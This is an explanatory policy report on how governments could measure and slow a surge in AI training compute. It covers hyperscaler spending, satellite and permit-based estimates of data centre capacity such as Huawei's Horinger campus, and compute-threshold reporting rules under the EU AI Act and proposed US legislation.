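# How governments could detect and slow a surge of investment in AI training compute

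## What runaway investment in AI compute means

Artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT learn by doing arithmetic on enormous amounts of data, and developers have so far found that more arithmetic tends to produce a more capable system. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train one model. Its unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic step on a chip. FLOP/s, which is easily confused with FLOP, measures a chip's speed in operations per second. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and usually also one of those trained with the most compute.

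Most of the money spent on compute comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. It appears in their accounts as capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Those four companies and Oracle together spent about $97 billion on capex in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects more than $800 billion for 2026.

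Runaway investment in AI compute is spending that keeps accelerating because each firm's spending pushes its rivals to spend more, too fast for revenue, safety checks or power supply to keep up. Investment can be large without being runaway. Capital expenditure figures can show whether spending is accelerating, but not whether rivalry is the cause or what the spending has outpaced. Most of the disagreement is about what it has outpaced.

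### How money becomes training compute

Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, estimates that a representative AI training campus costs roughly $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. The campus draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 average US households use. After cooling and other overheads, about 167 megawatts reach the computers, enough for some 1,170 of Nvidia's current high-density racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, so the campus has about 84,000 GPUs. A one-gigawatt campus, five times as large, costs about $41 billion.

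How much training does that buy? Price data in the Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) allow a rough answer. They put Nvidia's B300 chip at $17.20 for each trillion FLOP/s of speed, so $1 billion of these chips can do about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at full tilt. Real training runs fall well short of full tilt. If a developer gets a third of the theoretical speed (an assumption, for illustration) and trains for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the sum is:

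5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s × 7.8 × 10⁶ s × ⅓ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The building, the power and the rest of the equipment come on top of the billion.

But the price of compute keeps falling. In the same data, Nvidia's H100, from 2022, costs $25.27 per trillion FLOP/s, while Google's TPU v7, from late 2025, costs $5.64. A firm with a flat budget could therefore buy more compute every year. Compute is also growing faster than power use at the largest sites. According to *AI data centers*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten. Those rates mean compute grows about 3.3 times a year and power about 2.3 times. Anyone who tracks only dollars or only megawatts will tend to underestimate the growth in compute.

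*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a data centre into research, training and inference. Research consists mostly of many small experimental runs that test new methods. The methods that work go into a final large training run, which can occupy tens of thousands of connected GPUs in one place. Inference means answering users. Only the final run is "training" in the sense used in most proposals to slow AI, and a capex figure does not show what share of capacity that run uses. The owner can also change the division without buying anything, by moving chips between serving customers and training.

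Capex is an imperfect measure even of total AI capacity. It can overstate AI spending because it includes other investment. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, points out that Amazon, the biggest spender, puts a considerable share of its capex into warehouses and logistics. Servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. Capex can also understate AI spending, because hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres that others have built. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of hyperscalers' spending, describes projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion. Meta has committed to invest a fifth of that, and will pay to lease the sites from 2028 and 2029.

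Timing also makes it harder to infer compute from spending, because companies finish data centres before they fill them with servers. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet put about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking and 35% into data centres. The first category adds compute quickly, and Alphabet depreciates that equipment over about six years. Money spent on a data centre may add no compute for a year or more, but the building may then house several generations of chips.

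Soto and colleagues conclude that the trend in capital expenditure clearly reflects the AI boom, but that its level is hard to interpret. That seems right, and it matters for any government that wants to tie a rule to a dollar amount.

### How large and how fast

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, 22% more than in the previous quarter and 84% more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the whole of 2026 add up to $720–740 billion. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports faster growth for nearly the same firms, with spending up 118% in a year, from $105.8 billion to $230.4 billion in the latest quarter. Both counts come from company accounts, but PYMNTS adds Oracle and counts purchases of property and equipment, whereas Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon, at least,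 includes finance leases. A rule that uses a growth rate would have to specify which count it is based on.

The evidence on whether the acceleration will continue is mixed. The firms' early hints about 2027 all point to higher spending, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. But the four firms' total forecast for 2026 fell slightly in October, because Microsoft cut its own by $5 billion after suppliers delivered capacity late. PYMNTS cites a November Bank of America survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months. The survey measured investor sentiment, and no such cut had happened.

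How large the build-out is relative to the US economy depends on what one counts. *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) compared the five firms' capex in the first quarter of 2026, about $150 billion, with US GDP for that quarter and got about 2%. But that capex includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres in other countries. Epoch AI's figure for the same quarter is 1.4% of GDP, up from 0.7%. Using US national statistics, Epoch AI counts only computer spending above the 2015–2022 trend, then adds data centre construction and an estimate for networking. Its figure is the better measure of how much of the American economy goes into AI infrastructure, although it assumes that the old trend would have continued without AI.

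CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* attributes to Federal Reserve researchers an estimate that AI-related spending accounted for roughly 20% of US GDP over the preceding year. That can't be right, because US GDP is about $31 trillion a year, according to ColoradoBiz. A fifth of that is $6.2 trillion, nearly eight times the hyperscalers' total spending for 2026.

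The figure probably comes from the note by Soto and colleagues, which estimates how much AI-related investment contributed to GDP *growth*. The estimates are 1.01, 0.42, 0.14 and 0.73 percentage points for the four quarters from spring 2025 to early 2026, an average of about 0.58. If the economy grew at about 2.9% a year over that period, 0.58 points would be a fifth of the growth. In an economy that grew from $100 to $102.90, AI investment would account for 58 cents of the extra $2.90, not $20 of the $100. CBS News does not name the paper, so this is a reconstruction, but the categories CBS lists closely match the note's.

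Even a fifth overstates the data centres' share of growth. Software supplied 1.33 of the 2.30 points added over the four quarters, and much business software has little to do with training models.

AI investment adds little to GDP growth on net because much of the equipment is imported. GDP counts only what a country produces, so a chip bought from Taiwan is added as investment and subtracted as an import. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025, AI-related spending added about 0.75 percentage points to growth and net imports of computer equipment subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. Spending on computers rose by 16% that quarter, according to Federal Reserve data. A government that tracked only the net contribution to GDP growth would have seen almost no sign of a surge during one of the steepest quarters of the boom.

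Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, calculates that AI investment is rising by about 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year, compared with roughly 0.5 at the peak of the housing boom and 0.15 in the telecom boom of the 1990s, as Asianet Newsable reports. His AI figure may be too high. In the Federal Reserve data, annualised US spending on computers and data centre construction rose by about $173 billion (about 0.55% of GDP) between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. At that rate, AI investment would be growing roughly as fast as housing investment did at its peak, and still much faster than telecom investment did.

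During the telecom boom, US telecom firms raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002, according to figures that Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, takes from an earlier study. Demand for digital communication kept growing through the crash, and the fibre laid during the boom later carried internet traffic. AI chips age much faster than fibre, as Marciniak notes, so a crash in AI investment would leave less usable equipment behind. He also notes that most companies building AI infrastructure today are profitable, unlike the telecom entrants.

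Van Nieuwerburgh projects that investment would average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032 if US builders finish 183 gigawatts by 2032 and start on more. That is a larger share than the canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecom booms took. It is also more than double the share that Epoch AI measured in early 2026, so the projection is best read as a measure of planned investment.

### Three fears that share a word

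People who call all this "runaway" may be afraid of quite different things.

Investors and central banks mostly fear that spending will outrun revenue. They worry about a bubble, in which prices or investment depend on expected further rises and the assets will never earn enough to justify them. The four hyperscalers have less cash to absorb a shortfall, since their free cash flow (the cash left after capex) fell to $62 billion over the latest twelve months from $209 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. If the spending stopped, most of the damage would probably come through the stock market. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that the build-out alone had raised GDP by about 0.3%, and the build-out and the rise in share prices together by about 0.6%, though he notes that this is only one model. Capital Economics,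 a research firm quoted by CBS News, reaches a similar view by a different method. It estimates that a 10% fall in AI spending would take about 0.1% off growth, while a 20% fall in the S&P 500 would reduce GDP by 1% because wealthy households would spend less.

Others, many of them AI researchers, fear that spending will outrun safety work, and that a developer will train a model able to do serious harm before anyone knows how to test or control it. For this concern, the compute used in the largest training runs and the time between model generations matter far more than revenue. A profitable build-out would be worse than an unprofitable one because it would last. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In the Federal Reserve's copy of its results, that length rose from about one hour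 for a leading model of February 2025 to about twelve hours for one of February 2026. This measure tracks ability and provides little direct evidence of danger. Spending also doesn't account for all of the gain. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. If that is even roughly right, models would keep improving for a while on a frozen budget.

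The third fear is that AI will draw power, chips and workers away from the rest of the economy. Slok calls this a form of "Dutch disease", the economists' term for a booming sector taking resources from others. In West London, where data centres had taken up scarce grid capacity, some housing developers learned from 2022 that they might wait until 2037 for an electricity connection, although Marciniak notes that data centres were not the only cause. Carollo and colleagues find that the prices of memory chips and other inputs have risen enough to push up overall US inflation. Slok's remedy is to expand the supply of power, chips and infrastructure. That would help the housing developers, but it would also remove one of the few physical limits on training compute, which people who fear the models would want to keep.

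The fears about runaway investment conflict most plainly in a crash. Suppose that AI shares fall by half in 2028, lenders withdraw, and the hyperscalers cancel most of the campuses they had planned for the following year. Investors would lose heavily, households would cut back, and a central bank would want to cushion the fall, perhaps with cheaper credit. But the crash would also delay the next generation of training runs by a year or more, as those who fear the models had wanted, and cheaper credit would shorten that delay. Even the full delay might only partly relieve their fears, because the chips already in place would keep running and a developer with fewer customers could use more of them for training. A government that sets out to stop "runaway investment" without saying which harm it means could easily adopt policies that undermine each other.

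A government can also misread the signs. A false alarm is a signal to slow investment when no harmful surge is under way, and a missed surge is a harmful surge that no signal identified in time. Whether a surge counts as harmful depends on which harm people fear, so a warning that a bank supervisor dismisses as a false alarm may look correct to a safety researcher.

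## Counting data centres from satellite images and permits

Spending figures show what firms pay, but not where the chips are or when they start running. To fill that gap, Epoch AI has kept a public database of large AI data centres, the Frontier Data Centers Hub, since November 2025. Epoch AI publishes its method in detail, so the hub is a good test of how much an outsider can learn without access to company records.

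The hub opened with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By the end of November 2026, it listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power (the power available to the computers themselves), or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that the hub covered 46% of global capacity in early December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The world total could therefore be 1.3 to 3.3 times the hub's total.

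Because coverage has tripled, the hub's total has grown much faster than the world's capacity. Following a fixed set of sites over time would be a better way to detect a surge.

### From cleared land to a number of chips

Epoch AI's researchers usually start with company announcements, news and permit databases, and turn to satellite images once they have a town or county. For example, they learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. In images of Madison County, they found a large area of freshly cleared land, and the buildings there matched those at an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana.

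Analysts can distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse, which may also have a big flat roof, by its combination of cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. A building with only trucks and loading areas around its edge is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, which a government could easily afford.

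The cooling equipment is also the key to estimating power. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling system limits how much electricity they can use. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooler, counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans, which takes pictures with a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel or better. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into a cooling capacity per unit. Two formulas follow:

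IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of a site's total power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better information.

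At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model's estimate was 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in only two cases. Where it has another reference value, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's results fall between 77% and 118% of that value. But the researchers tuned the model on the same reference data, so errors at new sites may well be larger. They estimate that 80% of their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For an estimate of 500 megawatts, that means a one-in-five chance that the true figure is outside the range of about 360 to 700 megawatts.

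Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans, though a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Permits help with such cases. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists their number and capacity. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, Epoch AI compared six estimates based on permits, pictures and other evidence. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

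To get from power to chips, the researchers usually have to infer which chips are inside. They look at what the owner was buying one quarter earlier and then calculate:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

For servers that Nvidia did not design, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power draw by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server and the network. A site with 174 megawatts of IT power could therefore run 100,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each.

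Suppose that each of those chips can do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and that a developer gets 40% of that speed for 90 days. The training compute is then:

10⁵ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ s ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the power estimate were off by a factor of 1.4, the compute estimate would be 2.2 × 10²⁶ or 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The length of the run matters more. A 30-day run would use 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a 180-day run about 6 × 10²⁶, and the site would look the same from above either way.

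### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Researchers often have fewer permits to work with outside the United States, so the Chinese company Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder test. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the campus has 170 megawatts of IT power and as much computing capacity as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI compares sites using this "H100 equivalent", which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that it believes most frontier training runs use.

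The researchers dated the construction from successive pictures. Builders began clearing land on 8 October 2023. The first building was running by 11 June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August 2026. The best evidence that a building was running was coloured streaks around its cooling fans, which appear because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment while the blades move. Water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside were further hints.

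Three estimates of the site's power roughly agree. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a press account of Epoch AI's report, gives 286 megawatts based on the cooling of four buildings, one of them not yet running. The estimate from the substation was 304 megawatts, and the one from the backup generators was 230. Epoch AI then used Huawei's chip sales to infer that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the 910B.

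Official figures offer another check, but they may use a different number format. Local authorities put the computing capacity of the whole Horinger New Area, which has 62 data centre projects at various stages, at about 150,000 petaflops, or 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería a los* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's three working buildings alone is higher, at 1.6 × 10²⁰. The most likely explanation is that the authorities count 16-bit operations while Epoch AI counts 8-bit ones, which AI chips typically do twice as fast. Huawei would then have a little over half of the area's capacity, which is plausible. Comparing the two figures without checking the number format could therefore lead to an error of a factor of two.

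Comparisons between sites also go out of date quickly. On 6 November, Epoch AI put Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest site, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI owns in Tennessee. On 27 November, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1.11 million H100 equivalents. Three days later the figure was 1.475 million, which would make Horinger's share 5.5%. The hub adds capacity in steps, often a whole building at a time, so the increase does not mean that a third more chips arrived in three days. A government watching the hub for sudden growth would need to smooth the figures over several months.

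### Training a model or serving users

A data centre's roof looks the same whether the chips inside are training a model or answering users' questions. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, mainly to serve users. Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* attributes the plan to a Bloomberg report, and neither company has confirmed it. Huawei also designed the chip for training, and it can do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, the cluster could put 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP into training a model, but if DeepSeek uses it as reported, the training total will be close to zero.

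Outsiders may not know who uses a data centre. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis, as owned by SpaceXAI but used by a rival developer, Anthropic. For a site in Ulanqab with 50% more capacity than Huawei's campus, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) says only that the chips are "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

Without better information, a government would have to guess how much of a site's capacity goes into training, and a high guess would probably be wrong. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, although the leading developers' share may grow a lot within a few years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, and that final training runs account for a minority of research and development compute. The second finding draws on new evidence from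 the stock market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, so it may not hold for every company.

In late 2024, before Epoch AI's hub existed, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that outsiders could not easily work out the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists partly disagrees in a study whose author also worked on the hub. The study looked at one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found that company announcements did not always match what was at the sites. Epoch AI's results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power capacity. They were largely right about chips, since Epoch AI usually has to get the chip type from sales data.

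### How much warning construction gives

Horinger's first building took 20 months from land clearing to operation. A newer campus in Ulanqab took roughly 15 months to go from farmland and a small village in July 2025 to a working first phase of about 200 megawatts, according to an Al Jazeera satellite study reported in Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*. Epoch AI gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years for the large American sites in its first release to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power. The one-year figure, for Colossus 2, was the company's own projection.

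A government could not use all of that time, because the early signs are ambiguous. Huawei's builders cleared three zones at Horinger at once, but only two later got the cooling that AI chips need. Cooling equipment is much better evidence, but it arrives late. Building 1 was structurally complete in a picture from February 2025 and running less than four months later. Building 4 was complete except for several cooling towers that month, yet Epoch AI did not count it as operational until May 2026. So once an observer can be fairly sure what a building is for, there may be anywhere from a few months to more than a year left before it starts running.

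At the hub's launch, Epoch AI used these signs to forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026, which was very close to its estimate a year later. It also expected five American sites to pass one gigawatt of total power between January and July 2026. At the end of November, Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had 676 megawatts of IT power and Microsoft's site near Atlanta had 636. With the usual overheads of 20–50%, both were probably still short of a gigawatt. A government relying on the forecast would have expected capacity to arrive somewhat faster than it did.

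The record for computing capacity at a single site is also doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about sevenfold in the 20 months that Horinger's first building took, so a site that looks exceptional when construction starts may be ordinary by the time it opens. Watching for construction also gives no warning when an owner puts newer chips into an existing building.

### What a government could add

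Governments could supplement satellite images and permits with electricity records, because large sites already have meters. According to Epoch AI, data centres' average power use is typically 60–80% of their capacity. Meter readings would replace this general figure with a measurement for each site, and would show when a site that looks finished is idle.

It is much less clear whether a meter could also reveal training. Ansari's April 2026 survey of 20 monitoring and enforcement methods, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that large training runs draw high power for long periods. But so do climate simulations and other heavy scientific computing. Ansari found no published study that measured how often a power-based detector would report training where there was none.

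Whether the method is usable depends on that missing false-alarm rate. Suppose, for illustration, that five of the hub's 99 sites host a frontier training run in a given month and a detector catches all five. If it also flags 10% of the other 94 sites, it will raise about 14 alarms, nine of them false. If it flags only 1%, it will raise about six, one of them false. An official could act on the second detector's alarms but hardly on the first's, and without a measured false-alarm rate, the government can't tell which detector it has.

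Data from inside the site helps. Ansari cites classifiers that used network traffic and chip activity, as well as power, to recognise AI training with 95% overall accuracy across ten model architectures. However, that result comes from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises a training run.

Cloud companies' billing records are available now and include each customer's chip-hours and how its chips are connected. They don't cover developers who own their chips, and when a customer rents from several companies, each company has only part of the record. Requiring developers to report their own training runs would fill some of these gaps.

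Chip sales data can reveal capacity that nobody has found on the ground. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. Its median estimate would be about a third of the country's total compute.

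Satellites can also miss small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Running at 40% of their 8-bit speed, that many chips could do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. That is a fifth of the compute used in the 100,000-chip run worked out earlier, but six times the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act adds duties for developers.

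Only an inspection, or records from inside the building, would show directly what the chips are doing. Seven of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. Inspections between states would require a treaty, but within its own borders a government could pass a law giving inspectors access to records of the computing jobs run at a site. It could then use satellite images, meter readings and sales data to choose which sites to visit. A false alarm would result in little more than a wasted trip.

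## Reporting rules triggered by training compute

Governments can require developers to report what is going on inside a data centre instead of having to infer it. Most reporting rules for AI use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Legislators designed nearly all of these rules to find potentially dangerous models. Whether the reports would also reveal a surge of investment depends on what developers have to report, and how early.

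### The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can match the most advanced models, and so poses "systemic risk". The provider (the company that places the model on the EU market under its own name) must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The Commission originally suggested 10²² for this threshold, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick.

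Developers can estimate their training compute in two ways, which the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes as hardware-based and parameter-based. The hardware-based method multiplies chips, speed and time, as in the sums for data centres above. The parameter-based method usually relies on a rule of thumb:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

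Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of words in its training data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) reports that leading models use around 15 trillion tokens. With that much data, a model with a billion parameters needs about 9 × 10²² FLOP, just under the EU's lower threshold. A model with about 110 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP.

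Under the Act's recital 111, the total is cumulative and includes the computation used to improve a model before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. This leaves plenty of room for disagreement about, for instance, failed runs or data that the developer generated but never used. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two public sets of guidelines on such questions, one from an industry body and one in the EU's draft.

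A company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Under that wording, three companies could modify a model in turn, each adding 30% of the original compute, and none would become a provider even though the total would have nearly doubled.

Developers must give notice within two weeks after a model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 52* page still gives two weeks. A developer normally knows roughly how much compute a large run will use, so the wording suggests that notice may be due before training ends. Even without that clause, notice for a frontier model would come early in training, because the $1 billion of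 B300 chips in the earlier example would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days.

The notification comes early in the model's life, but by then the developer or the company renting it computing capacity has already bought the chips, and construction of the data centre probably began a year or more earlier. The notification also isn't a request for permission, so the developer can continue training while the Commission reads it.

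PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notification must include the estimated compute and how it was estimated. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, can also request technical documentation, which covers the model's design, computing resources and energy consumption. The office does not get figures for the developer's total spending or the computing capacity the developer has on order.

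The AI Office could still learn something about a surge by adding up the training compute in the notifications. Counting the models would be much less useful. If developers notified ten models of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one year and ten models of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the next, the count would stay the same even though total training compute had grown tenfold.

Even the sum would leave out a good deal of compute. The duties apply to models placed on the EU market. The Commission's definition of this includes some internal use, such as a model essential to a service for customers, but a developer that kept a model purely for its own research outside the EU might never have to notify anyone. Notifications also don't cover all the smaller experimental runs that take up much of a developer's compute.

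The European Commission could not enforce these duties with fines until 2 August 2026. In the year before that, the AI Office promised to treat companies that signed a voluntary code of practice as acting in good faith, even if they had not yet done everything in it. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a total based on notifications could miss some older models until then.

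Under the Act, a provider can also argue in its notification that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

### The American proposal to count clusters

The United States nearly adopted a rule covering chips as well as models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set two thresholds, which Caputo describes: 10²⁶ FLOP for training a model and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a data centre. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report every quarter if they planned, within the next six months, to carry out a training run above the first threshold or acquire a computing cluster above the second.

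A cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s running 8-bit arithmetic. At a third of its theoretical speed, it would take 35 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Huawei's campus at Horinger would be well over the 10²⁰ FLOP/s reporting threshold if it were in the United States, and Colossus 2 in Tennessee is now at almost 30 times the threshold.

This rule would have revealed an investment surge better than any other considered here. Officials would have seen the clusters that companies planned to acquire, including those that would never train a frontier model. Six months is short compared with the time it takes to build a data centre, but the chips are the most expensive part and usually go in last. So some of the money would still have been unspent, though perhaps already committed.

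A single threshold would have quickly become outdated because the largest sites are growing so fast. But reports could include each cluster's size, which would have let officials track the total however many clusters there were.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had made the rule final.

### Bills about models, money and megawatts

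The main federal proposals of 2026 return to thresholds for individual models. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in June, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer would have to publish a report before or when it released such a model. The report would have to cover items such as the model's languages, intended uses and risk assessments, but not its training compute or cost. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold and also requires a report at release, after the developer has bought the chips and paid for the training run.

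Obernolte's later bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), adds a trigger based on spending. (Its compute threshold is printed as "10✖26", evidently a misprint for 10²⁶ operations.) A frontier developer counts as "large" if, over the past 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as "very large" at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department before developing or operating a frontier model, and very large ones would need regular assessments by a licensed outside organisation.

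The government would publish the list of registered developers, so anyone could see how many had passed the $1 billion threshold. But the registration form covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and has no field for compute or spending. A developer whose spending rose from $10 billion to $100 billion would cross no further threshold. A company that only built data centres and rented them out would not have to register, because the duty applies to firms that have trained or begun training a frontier model. Since the test covers the previous three years, a company would typically appear on the list after it had spent the money. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists the bill as introduced on 23 July 2026 and in committee.

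Two other bills drop the compute threshold. Under the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would choose "capability or other thresholds", and developers would have seven days to report dangerous behaviour or capabilities, including evidence that a model can greatly speed up AI research. Officials might learn from such a report that progress was about to accelerate, but they would learn little about investment. The bill would also bar governments from using the reports to regulate the developer that filed them, except to deal with a risk to national security or public safety.

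Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would also define frontier models by capability. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to these models at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The agency could give advice but not block the release.

Warner's companion bill on data centres is more useful for tracking investment. It would apply to any facility with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not it runs AI. At least 180 days before opening, owners of new sites would have to send the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency estimates of electricity and water use, backup power and distance from neighbouring properties. Existing sites would report every year, and both agencies would publish the results. The bill would also void confidentiality agreements that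 blocked these disclosures.

A 25-megawatt site could power very roughly 25,000 H100s. At 40% of their 8-bit speed, those chips could do about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so the threshold is low enough to catch a site where a company could train a model covered by the federal bills. Judging by Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $8.2 billion for 200 megawatts, a 25-megawatt AI site would cost about $1 billion.

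The reports would include each site's power usage effectiveness, so an official could calculate the computers' share of the power instead of estimating it from the size of the cooling fans. But the owner would not have to name the chips, the tenant or the kind of work. The 180-day notice would come after most of the construction spending, though possibly before the chips were delivered. Negligently failing to report could cost up to $50,000 a day, which is a lot for a small operator but very little for a hyperscaler.

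King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the end of the session, but that Congress might return to the subject in 2027.

### Few firms at first

The argument for using training compute as a trigger is mostly practical. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, that developers can calculate it early, and that outsiders can verify it. No other measure they consider has all of these advantages. They recommend it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because two models trained with the same compute can carry quite different risks.

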